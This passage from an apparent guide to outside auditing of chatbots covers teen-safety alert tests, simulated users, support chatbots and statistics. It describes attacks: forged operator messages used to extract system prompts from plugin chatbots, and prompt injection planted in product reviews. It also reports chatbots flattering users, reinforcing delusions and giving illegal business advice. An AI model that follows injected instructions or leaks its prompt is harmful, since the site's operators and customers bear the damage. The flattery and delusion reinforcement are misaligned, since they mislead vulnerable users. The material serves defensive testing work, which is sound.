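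The psychiatrists had judged 792 of these 1,440 prompts serious enough to warrant a crisis resource. Four out of 792 is not a fair success rate, because one alert may cover a whole conversation and many of the prompts concerned conditions, such as mania, for which OpenAI does not promise alerts.

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework and then writes about suicide might be no better protected than the new accounts were.

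### Linking time or account history?

OpenAI offered another explanation when it reviewed a draft. It told the institute that a teen account and a parent account must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Publicly, it said that "the bulk" of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active, and that this made the findings inaccurate.

The institute checked its accounts and found that some, but not all, had passed three hours. Tom Siegel, its executive director, said in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that several accounts were past the activation period and still produced no alerts.

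Both statements can be true. Most of the accounts may have been too new and a few old enough, in which case the dispute is about those few. A handful of silent accounts can show that the alerts sometimes fail, but not how often.

According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute also said it had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched. That doesn't answer the objection, because a feature can be publicly available and still be inactive on an account linked an hour ago.

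The timing of the four alerts supports the institute's explanation less than the institute suggests. The accounts that produced alerts differed from those that didn't in their history and, almost certainly, in how long ago the testers had linked them. One alert arrived only three hours after the account's first crisis-level message, although the account could have built up a lot of history by then, since the testers sometimes sent close to 400 prompts in three hours. The institute dates another alert to 28 August, three days after the second round began, yet says the account had been tested for weeks. Both can be true only if the testers had used that account before the round started.

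OpenAI's explanation has gaps too. An earlier version of its help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, did not mention any delay. The revised version, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, warns that alerts may not be available for "up to a few hours" after accounts are linked. This is too vague to show which test accounts were ready. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI also suggested that a technical issue might have delayed messages.

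Staff review makes a missing alert even harder to interpret. OpenAI's reviewers look at each serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating before an alert goes out, and the company aims to notify parents within an hour. If no alert arrives, a tester watching the parent's inbox can't tell whether the software missed the conversation, a reviewer decided against an alert, or the alert was sent but not delivered.

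Two sets of records would do much to settle the dispute. The institute could publish when each account was linked, when its first and last messages were sent, and what the subject was. OpenAI could check its logs for the same accounts and report whether its software flagged each conversation, whether a reviewer saw it, and what the reviewer decided.

A new test could separate the two explanations without OpenAI's help. The testers would link several dozen accounts and leave them alone for two days. They would give some accounts no history, some a few weeks of homework questions, and some a history of earlier crises, and then run the same scripts on all of them. They would need to watch the parents' inboxes for at least a week, since one of the original alerts took three days. If the accounts without a history produced alerts as readily as the others, linking time would be the better explanation.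 If only the accounts with earlier crises produced alerts, the institute would be right.

Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, the delay matters to parents. A parent who links the accounts because of a frightening evening may get no alerts that evening. The objection also doesn't affect most of the other findings. The tests of crisis referrals ran for weeks, and the hotlines were missing from ChatGPT's answers, not from messages to parents.

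The institute has interests that could bias its findings in either direction. Its funders include philanthropies and industry, among them the OpenAI Foundation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*. Common Sense Media as a whole also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to the Associated Press story *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026). Common Sense Media also sponsored Adam's Law, a new California statute on chatbots and children. The institute says that it has complete editorial independence and that OpenAI had no say over the findings. Publishing the full conversations would let others check the findings without relying on that assurance.

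### What an invented teenager leaves out

The accounts in the wider mental-health test had histories unlike a real teenager's. Before the launch, the testers asked about 13 clinical conditions from a single account with its memory switched on. Its history therefore looked like that of a 13-year-old who had gone through depression, mania, psychosis, an eating disorder and more within a few weeks. Such an account might trigger alerts more easily than a real one, and its memories might also change ChatGPT's answers. A separate account for each condition would be more realistic, but each would need its own history.

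Personas are weakest at testing safeguards that respond to behaviour. OpenAI tries to predict which users are under 18, whatever age they gave, from signals such as the topics they discuss and when they are active. The testers tried to get several accounts registered to 19-year-olds classified as under 18. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts on locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched an account to the teen mode, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this.

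The test shows that telling ChatGPT your age may not be enough to get the protections. It can't show how often its age prediction misses real teenagers, because they leave signals over months, including some that adult testers may not have thought to imitate.

Testing the product can also reveal things that nobody planned to look for and that an API test would miss. Deep into a conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT interrupted and prompted the user to choose between two versions of its answer. In another conversation, about disordered eating, it prompted the user for an App Store rating.

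### Letting a language model play the user

Some failures appear only after many messages. In November 2025 Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory published an *AI Risk Assessment* of how four major chatbots handled teenagers' mental-health conversations. The chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted answers to clear prompts in brief exchanges, but in longer conversations their safeguards weakened, and they got distracted or missed hints that a user was in trouble. Companies replied that they had updated their products since the tests. Repeating tests on recorded dates, as was done before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, makes such claims easier to check.

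Testers who split a test into short chats can miss safeguards as well as failures. OpenAI promises teenagers reminders to take a break. The institute's testers saw only two, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over different chats.

Testers can hold long conversations by hand, but this takes up a tester's whole day, and no two testers play a part the same way. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the part instead. The tester describes a person, what that person wants and how the conversation should develop. The model writes an opening message, software passes it to the chatbot and returns the answer, and the model replies in character. This continues for a set number of turns. Kirgis and colleagues used this method for their 20-turn conversations about delusions.

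Because the simulated user reads each answer, it can argue, change the subject or press harder after a refusal. A fixed list of prompts, like CCDH's, can't adapt this way, and the next prompt may make no sense after an unexpected answer. But with a fixed list, testers can send the same words to every product. Two simulated conversations may start identically and be about different things by the tenth turn, so a tester needs many of them to compare two chatbots.

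The simulated user is also a chatbot with habits of its own. It may write longer and tidier messages than a distressed teenager would, or give in too quickly when the product pushes back. If its maker trained it to avoid discussing self-harm, it may soften the role or refuse to play it. A real user might close the app after the third unhelpful answer, while a simulated one continues to turn 20. Long sessions happen, but OpenAI says fewer than 2% of teen users spent more than three hours in a row on ChatGPT, Engadget reports. Testers should not present an average over many long conversations as the average user's experience.

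*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) shows how much a fully simulated test can miss. The researchers built MySQA, a research assistant that tailors its reports to the reader. They first tested it with invented users and *LLM judges*, language models that grade another system's answers. MySQA beat its competitors on citations and on following personalised instructions. Then they interviewed people who had used an online version and found nine kinds of error that the judges could not detect.

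The study replaced the simulated users and the automatic graders at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. A simple precaution is to have people read a sample of the simulated conversations next to real ones on the same subject. If the readers can easily pick out the simulated user, the tester should rewrite its instructions before collecting thousands more conversations.

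### Borrowing real accounts

Real users' accounts contain memories, preferences and locations that a tester could not easily invent. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) reports the largest comparison between answers from real users' accounts and answers from an API. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 questions and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers sent the same questions through the API to the matching models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any information about the users.

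Nine of the questions asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. Real users got more varied answers than the API gave on all nine. When asked which companies the user might like, the models suggested Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% of the time through the API, compared with 35% and 37% in real accounts.

The other four questions came from benchmarks, two on medicine and two on ethics. On one medical question, the answers collected through real accounts included all four options, though only one was correct. The researchers had picked benchmark questions whose answers already varied through the API, so most exam questions would probably vary less.

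Wang, Ho and Koyejo attribute the differences to personalisation. Comparing chat windows with the API can't establish that by itself, because chat windows also have hidden instructions and other layers that the API lacks. The researchers could have tested their explanation by asking the same questions in the same chat windows from new accounts with empty memories. If those answers had been as uniform as the API's, personalisation would be the likely cause.

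The preparation may also have made some accounts more personalised. According to the survey form in the preprint *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, the researchers told ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in their standing instructions.

People also make mistakes when they copy and paste. The researchers asked for links to some of the conversations and checked 50 of them. Fifteen did not work and three led to a different question. Of the remaining 32, four contained earlier messages, although the participants should have started a new chat each time, and one had the wrong content. Among 400 participants, an error rate of one in 32 would mean about 12 wrong entries per question, which could be enough to add an option that the chatbot never chose.

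Of the 1,606 people who began the survey, 800 finished it. Some did not want to create a chatbot account or log in to one, and others found the chatbot too slow. We can therefore learn little from the study about people who are careful with their privacy, whose accounts may contain less for a chatbot to use.

### Imitating a user's history

Borrowing accounts is too slow for a full benchmark, so Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tried to imitate personalisation through the API. They preceded each question with either a conversation from WildChat (a public collection of real ChatGPT logs) or a short description of an invented person. The descriptions made the recommendations at least as varied as those in real accounts, and often more varied.

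However, equal variety doesn't make the imitation accurate. Two groups of users could get equally varied lists of restaurants with almost no names in common. A tester needs to check that the imitation changes the answers the way a real history does, and the researchers released their data partly for that purpose.

They then gave 514 exam questions to ten simulated users. The scores varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any plain run. Personalisation might explain this, but any irrelevant text before an exam question might also lower the score. Putting text unrelated to the user, such as a weather report, before the questions would help to distinguish the two explanations.

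For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini's answers after an old conversation included at least one it had not given in ten plain runs. Ten more plain runs would probably have produced some new answers too, though the researchers don't report how many, so the share caused by personalisation is likely smaller than 23%.

### Donated conversations

A tester who borrows a user's account still chooses the questions. In *data donation*, users instead hand over conversations they have already had, as links or as a file exported from their account. Sandvig and colleagues would call this a noninvasive user audit. Wang, Ho and Koyejo included a small data donation in their survey, offering participants an extra $0.40 to paste in what ChatGPT had stored about them.

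Donated conversations can contain things that no tester would think to write or have time to reproduce. Engadget reports that after Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in early 2025, her mother found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT. Even a test lasting several weeks will not recreate a relationship of that length.

People who donate their chatbot conversations choose which ones to give. They may keep back embarrassing ones, or come forward because something went badly wrong, so the share of donated conversations that contain a failure can't be taken as the share among all users. Donors also ask different questions, which makes it hard to compare products, and they may not know which model answered or which settings were on. The conversations can include private details about relatives and friends who never agreed to take part, and the tester has to remove these before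 sharing the data.

A tester can use donated conversations to write better personas, or replay the donor's messages to the current product. Replaying works best for the first message, because the donor wrote the later ones in reply to the old version's answers, and they may not fit if the current version answers differently. When a message no longer fits, a simulated user can take over, using the rest of the real conversation as a guide to how the person wrote.

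## How do outsiders test the support chatbot on a company's website?

Shops, airlines, banks and public offices use support chatbots to answer questions about their own rules and services. Testers can check many of these answers against a published policy or a law, which is harder to do with ChatGPT's advice on a headache or a quarrel. Mistakes can also be expensive. A customer may buy a ticket because the chatbot wrongly promised a refund, or an employer may break the law because the chatbot said an illegal practice was legal.

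### Who answers for a chatbot's promise?

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The airline's chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, claimed the reduced fare within a week, and spent months asking for a partial refund.

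British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute, a small claim, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers need not check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

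The ruling has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Air Canada also never produced the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal did not decide whether a clear term or disclaimer would have protected the airline. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, although the tribunal's reasoning would apply either way. The conversation took place earlier in the month that ChatGPT was released, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the technology.

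Moffatt's screenshot of the answer was important evidence. A tester should save what a customer would need in a dispute: the full answer, the pages it links to, and any disclaimer on the screen. Contradictions between the chatbot and the company's own pages are especially useful because the tester can prove them without interpreting the law.

### Finding the supplier and the stated purpose

The chat window may appear only on certain pages, or after the visitor accepts a consent notice or enters an email address. Once it is open, the tester tries to find out who supplied it. Many small organisations install a *plugin*, a ready-made add-on that connects their site to a commercial language model. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) searched the August 2024 edition of a public web archive for the distinctive text that each of 17 such plugins leaves in a page's code,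 and found 10,417 sites.

Some chatbot plugins for WordPress, a website-building system, send messages from the website's own server to the model company, which the site owner pays directly. Others send them to the plugin's supplier, which forwards them to the model company and charges the site owner a fee. Knowing the supplier helps testers because sites that use the same plugin often share its faults.

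The underlying model is harder to identify. Kaya and colleagues asked chatbots for their knowledge cutoff dates, but many replied with dates from the operator's documents or instructions.

A page can contain a chatbot plugin's code even if the chatbot doesn't work. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites, only 125 had a chatbot that answered. Thirteen of the broken chatbots had used up their owners' OpenAI quotas.

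Next the tester needs to know what the chatbot is for, which the owner may explain in a launch announcement, a help page or the chatbot's greeting. The City of New York's *Mayor Adams releases first of its kind plan* (2023) introduced a chatbot for business owners with the promise of "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Testers could fairly hold the chatbot to that promise on any question those pages covered, but not on topics the city never offered, such as medicine.

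### Ordinary questions in New York

Five months later, The Markup published *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). Its reporters had asked the chatbot about everyday business matters, and it answered that employers could take workers' tips and that landlords could discriminate by source of income, both of which were illegal. It also approved of businesses refusing cash, which was illegal too, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024).

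Whether employers can take workers' tips is a good model for a test question. It was within the chatbot's stated purpose, the law gave a definite answer, and an owner who followed the chatbot's answer would have harmed workers. The chatbot also supplied a link. Boing Boing's *New York City’s AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) points out that the linked page did not address whether employers could take tips, which section 196-d of the state's labour law forbids. Testers should open every link in an answer, since a link to an official page can make a wrong answer look reliable.

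The reporters published examples of failures but no error rate. The examples showed that owners could not safely rely on the chatbot. *New York City’s AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported days later that the city had nevertheless left it online. Officials then added disclaimers and improved some answers, but they also appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Testers who repeat an audit after such changes need to count refusals separately from correct answers, because a chatbot could otherwise seem to improve just by answering fewer questions.

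The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) shows that repeating or rewording questions can reveal inconsistent answers. The auditors worked outside the technology office that ran the chatbot, though they could demand its records. When they asked about business waste disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It gave a useful answer about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the responses. Like the dialect audit of Amazon's Rufus, these examples suggest that the chatbot served some people worse because of how they wrote.

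### What does 95% accuracy mean?

The technology office replied that its chatbot was more than 95% accurate every week. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts "recorded" instead of the number of questions asked. If it had used the number of questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 would have ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The office had also left out answers that its staff classified as having "room for improvement".

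The two sides disagreed about user feedback for a similar reason. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, and 70 of them rated an answer. Fifty ratings were negative, which is 71% of the ratings but only about 2.3% of the questions. The second figure is close to the office's claim that negative feedback was around 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure is an error rate, because people who get a bad answer may be more likely to rate it, and people who leave no rating may still have received false information.

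An outside tester can avoid this dispute by fixing the questions and the grading rules in advance. For each question, the tester writes down the correct answer, the law or page that supports it, and the date they checked it. The tester grades each answer as correct, incomplete, wrong or missing, and reports how many fall into each group. Some of the questions should be ones that the chatbot ought to pass to a member of staff.

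In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. His spokesperson told The Markup that a member of his transition team had seen the reporting on the chatbot's mistakes. The city had taken it down by 4 February, almost two years after the first investigation.

### Weaknesses in chatbot plugins

After asking ordinary questions, a tester may try to make the chatbot ignore its instructions or reveal private information. Some of these failures come from the website software around the model, and those can affect thousands of sites.

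Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, who are connected with the AI security institute ACTION, reported early results in a poster, *Wild Chatbots*. They examined 20 chatbot plugins on 3,094 sites. Eight plugins, used on more than 1,500 sites, did not verify the chat history. Three plugins exposed system prompts, and three exposed documents supplied by the operator. For the full paper, Kaya and colleagues narrowed the list to 17 plugins but searched much more of the web. They again found eight that did not verify the history, on about 8,000 sites.

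A model needs the earlier messages each time it writes a reply. The eight plugins kept those messages in the visitor's browser and accepted whatever the browser sent back, so a visitor could alter what the chatbot had supposedly said. In seven of the plugins, a visitor could also add messages labelled as the operator's instructions. Such instructions take priority over users' messages, so a false label gets around part of the model's own defences.

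Kaya and colleagues tried to extract the chatbot's system prompt on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt worked on 1% of the sites. Adding a forged message from the operator raised this to 56%, and a forged message from the chatbot raised it to 55%. At least one method worked on 219 sites. The researchers could not see the real prompts, so they counted an answer as a leak if at least three sentences looked like operator instructions. The model may have invented a few of the leaked prompts, but that would hardly explain such a large increase.

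Developers can prevent forged messages by storing the history on the server, or by adding a digital signature to each message so that the server can detect changes. The researchers notified the eight developers in October 2024, and the most popular plugin moved its message handling to the server by December. The second most popular now logs a warning when it detects a forgery, but its developer said some features depend on editing messages. By April 2025 about 5,700 sites contained one of the seven plugins for which the researchers report no fix. Fewer sites have a working chatbot, because many of them contain a plugin that no longer functions.

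Four plugins in the full study sent the system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions to the model, to the visitor's browser in readable form. Anyone who inspected the page's traffic could read it without tricking the model. One of the four developers fixed the fault promptly. Developers should keep the prompt on the server, and operators should leave passwords and other secrets out of it, because a model may reveal its instructions anyway.

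According to the poster, three plugins exposed documents that site operators had uploaded, word for word, on more than 250 university sites. Some of the documents contained potentially private information, such as email addresses. Plugins should search the documents on the server and return only the passage needed for an answer. Operators should also remove personal details before uploading documents, but Kaya and colleagues found no plugin with a built-in tool for removing them.

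Fifteen of the 17 plugins can copy text from the operator's website into the chatbot's reference material, and they do not separate the operator's own text from comments by strangers. In an attack called *indirect prompt injection*, somebody could hide instructions in a product review, and the chatbot might follow them when another customer asks about the product.

The researchers did not post any such reviews. They selected 100 online shops with working chatbots, 36 of which displayed reviews on their product pages. They asked each of those 36 chatbots about a complaint in an existing review, and 13 answered with details from it. This shows that strangers' text reached the model at 13 shops, but not that an attack would have succeeded there. A plugin can reduce the risk by leaving reviews out or labelling them as untrusted. In the researchers' laboratory copies, attacks still succeeded about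 5–10% of the time with the safest label and a strict system prompt.

### Attaching a red-teaming program

Testers can write adversarial messages by hand or use a program, such as Promptfoo, PyRIT, DeepTeam or Dreadnode, that generates them and adjusts each one to the previous reply. To connect the program to a particular chatbot, the tester needs an adapter like those Klem and Peters wrote for each chatbot site.

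Support chat windows are harder to test than they look. Kaya and colleagues could not automate their check of whether chatbots worked across all 17 plugins, because the plugins used different kinds of connection and some required an email address or consent first. The same plugin could also behave differently from site to site.

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a Tencent system that tests an *agent*, a chatbot or similar program that can use tools, through conversation alone. The tester enters the connection details in a configuration file instead of writing a custom adapter. The system tries stronger attacks in stages and has rules for when to stop, because every message to a hosted product costs money and counts toward a rate limit. It checks for some leaks with a *canary token*, a unique piece of text that should appear in an answer only if protected material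 has leaked.

A tester learns nothing about a chatbot's defences from an attack that never reaches it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a failed delivery or a timeout does not count as resistance. Suppose a program sends 100 attacks, of which 30 time out and seven succeed. The success rate is 7 out of 70, or 10%, and the tester should report the 30 timeouts separately. If all 70 delivered attacks had failed, the chatbot might be secure, or the program's attacks might have been weak.

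### When has an attack succeeded?

Whether a chatbot's reply is enough to show a failure depends on what the tester is looking for. If the tester is looking for false promises, a reply that makes one is itself the failure. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, caused Moffatt's loss just by giving him false information about refunds. But if the tester is trying to obtain an unauthorised refund, a reply that claims to have issued one is weak evidence, because a language model can write that sentence without using any tool.

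| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot replies that it has issued a refund | It makes the claim | Whether anything happened |
| The page's traffic contains a request to a refund tool | The model tried to use the tool | Whether the company's system accepted the request |
| The tester's order page lists the refund | The system recorded it | Whether staff will cancel it |
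| The money reaches the tester's account | The refund went through | Whether the chatbot or a person approved it |

Older testing tools often check only the chatbot's replies. Clerissi and Micucci (2026), in *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, give the example of a chatbot that books appointments. A scripted test sends it prepared messages and compares each reply with a list of acceptable ones. The user learns of the booking only through the chatbot's confirmation, so the test could pass even if no appointment reached the calendar.

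GreyZone, a set of 46 test scenarios built around ten open-source applications, requires evidence from the application itself that an attack worked. In one scenario, the attacker poses as a seller who can post a product review and tries to make a customer's shopping assistant email the customer's private order details to the attacker. A separate program searches the outgoing mail for the customer's actual data. This check detects false claims of success and can also detect harmful actions that the assistant's reply doesn't mention.

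All four red-teaming programs connect to GreyZone, but Zhou and colleagues have so far tried only Promptfoo, on a coding assistant and a workplace platform, so their work is more useful as a guide to measuring success than as evidence about support chatbots. Outsiders also can't read a company's mail server or database, so they can usually verify a chatbot's action only where it affects their own order, inbox or bank account.

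A dispute over Eurostar's chatbot shows why the standard of success matters. The security firm Pen Test Partners found four weaknesses in the chatbot, according to CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*. One resembled the plugin fault: the server properly checked only the latest messages, and a visitor could alter earlier ones. A critic, mldangelo, objected in *Eurostar chatbot analysis* that the firm had not demonstrated access to other customers' data or any unauthorised action. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* adds that the chatbot was not connected to the customer database.

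The firm had good reason to report the weaknesses, and Eurostar fixed them before publication. The evidence supports the claim that visitors could get past the chatbot's guardrails, but not that they could steal customer records. The fault could have been much more serious if Eurostar had left it unfixed and later connected the chatbot to a database of customer records.

Many support chatbots can already use tools. In April 2025, Kaya and colleagues found 144 chatbots with active tools among sites using the most popular plugin, which had introduced tools only two months earlier. Forty could use the appointment service Calendly, and 42 had tools that the site owners had built for tasks such as order tracking. In laboratory tests, the researchers tried to make models send staff a notification containing a malicious link. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called the notification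 tool with that link and the wrong channel. Stricter system prompts did not prevent this, but rewriting the tool's instructions reduced the success of attacks on tools by 40–75%.

### Staff, bookings and other customers

Testing a live support chatbot can involve people who never agreed to take part. Ten of the 144 chatbots could send messages to staff through Slack, so a harmless test question might interrupt somebody's work. If an employee joins the chat, the tester should explain that it is a test and end the conversation. Testers should also send few messages, especially on small sites, because thousands of test prompts could use up the owner's money. A shop can easily lose its chatbot, as the 13 chatbots that had run out of quota show.

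A test booking may take an appointment or a seat that a real customer needs. Testers should use their own orders, choose bookings they can cancel without harming anyone, and stop before the final step if they can't undo it. To test refunds or payments repeatedly, they need the company to provide a separate copy of its system. For this reason, GreyZone uses simulated services and restores the data between runs.

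A tester can check whether a chatbot mixes up customers' data by opening two accounts, putting an unusual but harmless phrase in the first, and asking about it from the second. This can reveal a leak without exposing anyone else's data. If another customer's details appear, the tester should stop, keep only what is needed to report the fault, and tell the company privately.

As precautions on live sites, Kaya and colleagues included contact details in their requests, offered a way to opt out, confined each test to a temporary session and kept the collected prompts within the team. They also read the page's code to learn which tools were active instead of triggering the tools. Site owners probably still had few chances to see the contact details and object, because the most popular plugin routes messages through its supplier and its dashboard did not show the forged messages.

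Reporting a flaw privately can also lead to conflict with the company. Pen Test Partners tested Eurostar's chatbot without being hired to, but under Eurostar's programme for reporting security flaws. When the firm pressed for a response, its researchers were allegedly told that their actions could be viewed as blackmail (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Testers should keep a dated record of every message to the company and never make payment a condition of reporting a fault.

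## How sure can an outside tester be of a result?

A tester who catches a chatbot giving dangerous advice needs different evidence for each of three possible claims: that the product can fail in this way, that it fails at a certain rate on the test prompts, or that it fails at a certain rate when the public uses it.

One case is enough to show that a failure can happen, provided the record rules out a doctored screenshot or a misread answer. Moffatt's screenshot showed that Air Canada's chatbot could wrongly promise a refund, even if it had answered every other customer correctly.

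To measure a failure rate for the test prompts, the tester needs a fixed set of prompts, a rule for what counts as a failure, and enough answers to limit the effect of chance. If the tester picked the prompts at random from a larger collection, the rate is also an estimate for the rest of that collection.

The failure rate in ordinary use depends on what people type, how often they type it, and which accounts they use. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 20% of a tester's messages about a crisis, and real crisis messages resemble the tester's. The failure then affects one in 500 of all messages if one in 100 is about a crisis, but one in 50,000 if one in 10,000 is. The company can estimate the share of messages about a crisis from its logs, but outsiders rarely can. Their tests therefore mostly show what can go wrong and how often it goes wrong on the test prompts.

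For the conversations about delusions, Kirgis and colleagues told their simulated user to trust the chatbot, let itself be led into delusional thinking, and never end the conversation. They acknowledge that they did not calibrate this user against real conversations. Their scores are good evidence that GPT-5 handled a very suggestible user better than GPT-4o did, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT encourages delusions in ordinary use.

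### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

Graders mark answers using a written rule called a *rubric*, and some rubrics leave much less room for disagreement than others. Wang and colleagues mostly needed to know which letter or number a chatbot had chosen. When one of them checked 1,280 items by hand, she agreed with the software on 98.7%. The two research assistants who graded each conversation for Kirgis and colleagues had a harder job, and the correlation between their marks was 0.41 across the eight individual behaviours, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. It was 0.52 for the summary scores, which combine the behaviours into helpful and harmful groups.

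| Behaviour | Correlation between the two people | Correlation between GPT-5 and each person |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting outside help | 0.68 | 0.75 and 0.69 |
| Escalation | 0.45 | 0.53 and 0.52 |
| Calming things down | 0.39 | 0.38 and 0.52 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 0.37 | 0.56 and 0.54 |
| Pushing back | 0.22 | 0.43 and 0.43 |
| Flattery | 0.21 | 0.38 and 0.42 |
| Changing the subject | 0.11 | 0.29 and 0.38 |
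| Harmful advice | 0.09 | 0.25 and 0.20 |

A suggestion to call a hotline is easy to recognise. The two graders disagreed about harmful advice partly because one often marked a passage as harmful advice while the other marked it as reinforcing a delusion. Both labels count as harmful, so this kind of disagreement affects the summary score less. Kirgis and colleagues suggest training graders more and using fewer, non-overlapping categories.

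Noisy grades can still support a conclusion about a large difference, because random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of replies. The grades are poor evidence about any single reply.

Readers also need to know what a score measures. Kirgis and colleagues describe GPT-5's flattery score of 0.78 in ChatGPT as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. But the score adds up the strength of each instance, rated from 1 to 3, so it could mean about four mild instances in every five replies, or one strong instance in every four.

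The 98.7% figure is also limited because the check covered almost only answers that the software had marked wrong or unreadable. It could find correct answers that the software had rejected, but would rarely have found wrong answers that the software had accepted. A better check would include random answers from both groups.

Language models can grade far more answers than people can, but a tester has to check their grades against people's for each new rubric. In the study of delusions, GPT-5's grades correlated slightly better with each human grader's than the two human graders' did with each other. Klem and Peters found that GPT-4o agreed less with either of their two human graders than the two agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.36 and 0.62 for the two people, depending on the form of sycophancy, and between 0.19 and 0.34 for GPT-4o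 and either person.

Their figures also show why a single overall check may not be enough. On framing, the published percentages imply that GPT-4o flagged 19 (76%) of the 25 replies that both people had marked as uncritical, and 24 of the 58 that both had cleared. A judge with these error rates should flag at most about 76% of any large batch, even if every reply in it is uncritical. Yet GPT-4o flagged about 93% of ChatGPT's replies in the chat window. The 76% is imprecise because it rests on 25 replies, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval is only about 91%. GPT-4o probably treated ChatGPT's replies differently from the mixture in the check, so the check can't be used to correct ChatGPT's score. Correcting scores would take a separate hand-graded sample for each chatbot, and ideally for each route.

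Graders should not know which system wrote an answer, because they may grade a system lower if they expect it to do worse. Klem and Peters hid the model and the route from their human graders. The research assistants in the delusion study pasted messages into ChatGPT themselves and graded the replies as they arrived, so they could see which product they were judging.

### When nothing happens

Testers sometimes look for an event and never see it. In the test of ChatGPT for Teens, more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alert to a parent. This result can put an upper limit on the alert rate, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

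If a share *p* of such accounts produces an alert, the chance that none of *n* accounts does so is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 13 accounts, the bound is about 21%. If alerts went out for one in five such accounts, the testers would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none. For 300 trials without an event, the bound is about 1%, so a tester who sends 300 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failure can reasonably say that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1%.

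The formula assumes that every trial could have produced the event. In this test, only some of the accounts had passed the three-hour delay that OpenAI describes. Accounts where the feature was inactive provide no evidence of how well it works, so the tester has to leave them out.

| Accounts with working alerts, out of 13 | Upper bound on the alert rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 3 | 63% |
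| 1 | 95% |
| 0 | None: any rate is possible |

Nobody should quote the 21% as a finding about working alerts without knowing which row applies. Testing more accounts wouldn't help if the testers made the same mistake with all of them. Three hundred accounts with inactive alerts would give a bound of 1%, but it wouldn't apply to working alerts. A tester should first show that the feature can work on the test accounts, for example by triggering one alert on purpose.

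The formula also assumes independent trials. The testers played only four invented teenagers, and accounts that follow the same script may well get the same result. If they always did, there would be only four independent cases, and the bound would be 53% even if the alerts worked on every account.

### Asking the same question again

A tester who asks a chatbot the same question 300 times learns a lot about how it answers that question but little about how it answers others.

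Wang and colleagues put 100 pairs of Reddit quarrels to Claude Haiku five times each in the chat window. This gave 500 results, but Haiku usually did the same thing with a pair each time. Statisticians estimate how many independent results such data are worth with this formula:

effective number = total results ÷ (1 + (runs per prompt − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* measures how similar the results for the same prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different prompts) to 1 (identical). Haiku's published score and test-retest agreement imply an *r* of about 0.83, so the 500 results give about as much information as 116 independent ones. This makes the margin of error on Haiku's score about 9 percentage points either way, whereas treating all 500 results as independent would give about 4.4.

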